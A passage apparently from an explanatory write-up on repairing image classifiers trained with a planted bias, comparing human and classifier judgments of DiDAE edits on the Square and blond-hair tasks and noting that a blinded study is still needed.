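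The repair experiments add a little evidence about people. In most of them, the images were judged by another classifier, trained without the planted bias, which can detect changes that a person would miss. For DiDAE, Bender and colleagues also judged the edits themselves. They looked at a collage of before-and-after images for each kind of edit and decided once whether that kind changed a relevant feature or a misleading one. On Square, the gain was 80.1%, about the same as with the classifier as judge. On blond hair, the gain was 20.9%, down from 32.7% with the classifier, because the edits separated the features less cleanly and one decision had to cover every edit of the same kind. Bender and colleagues had invented the method and knew what they were looking at. They say that a blinded study, with unselected images from every method, is still needed.
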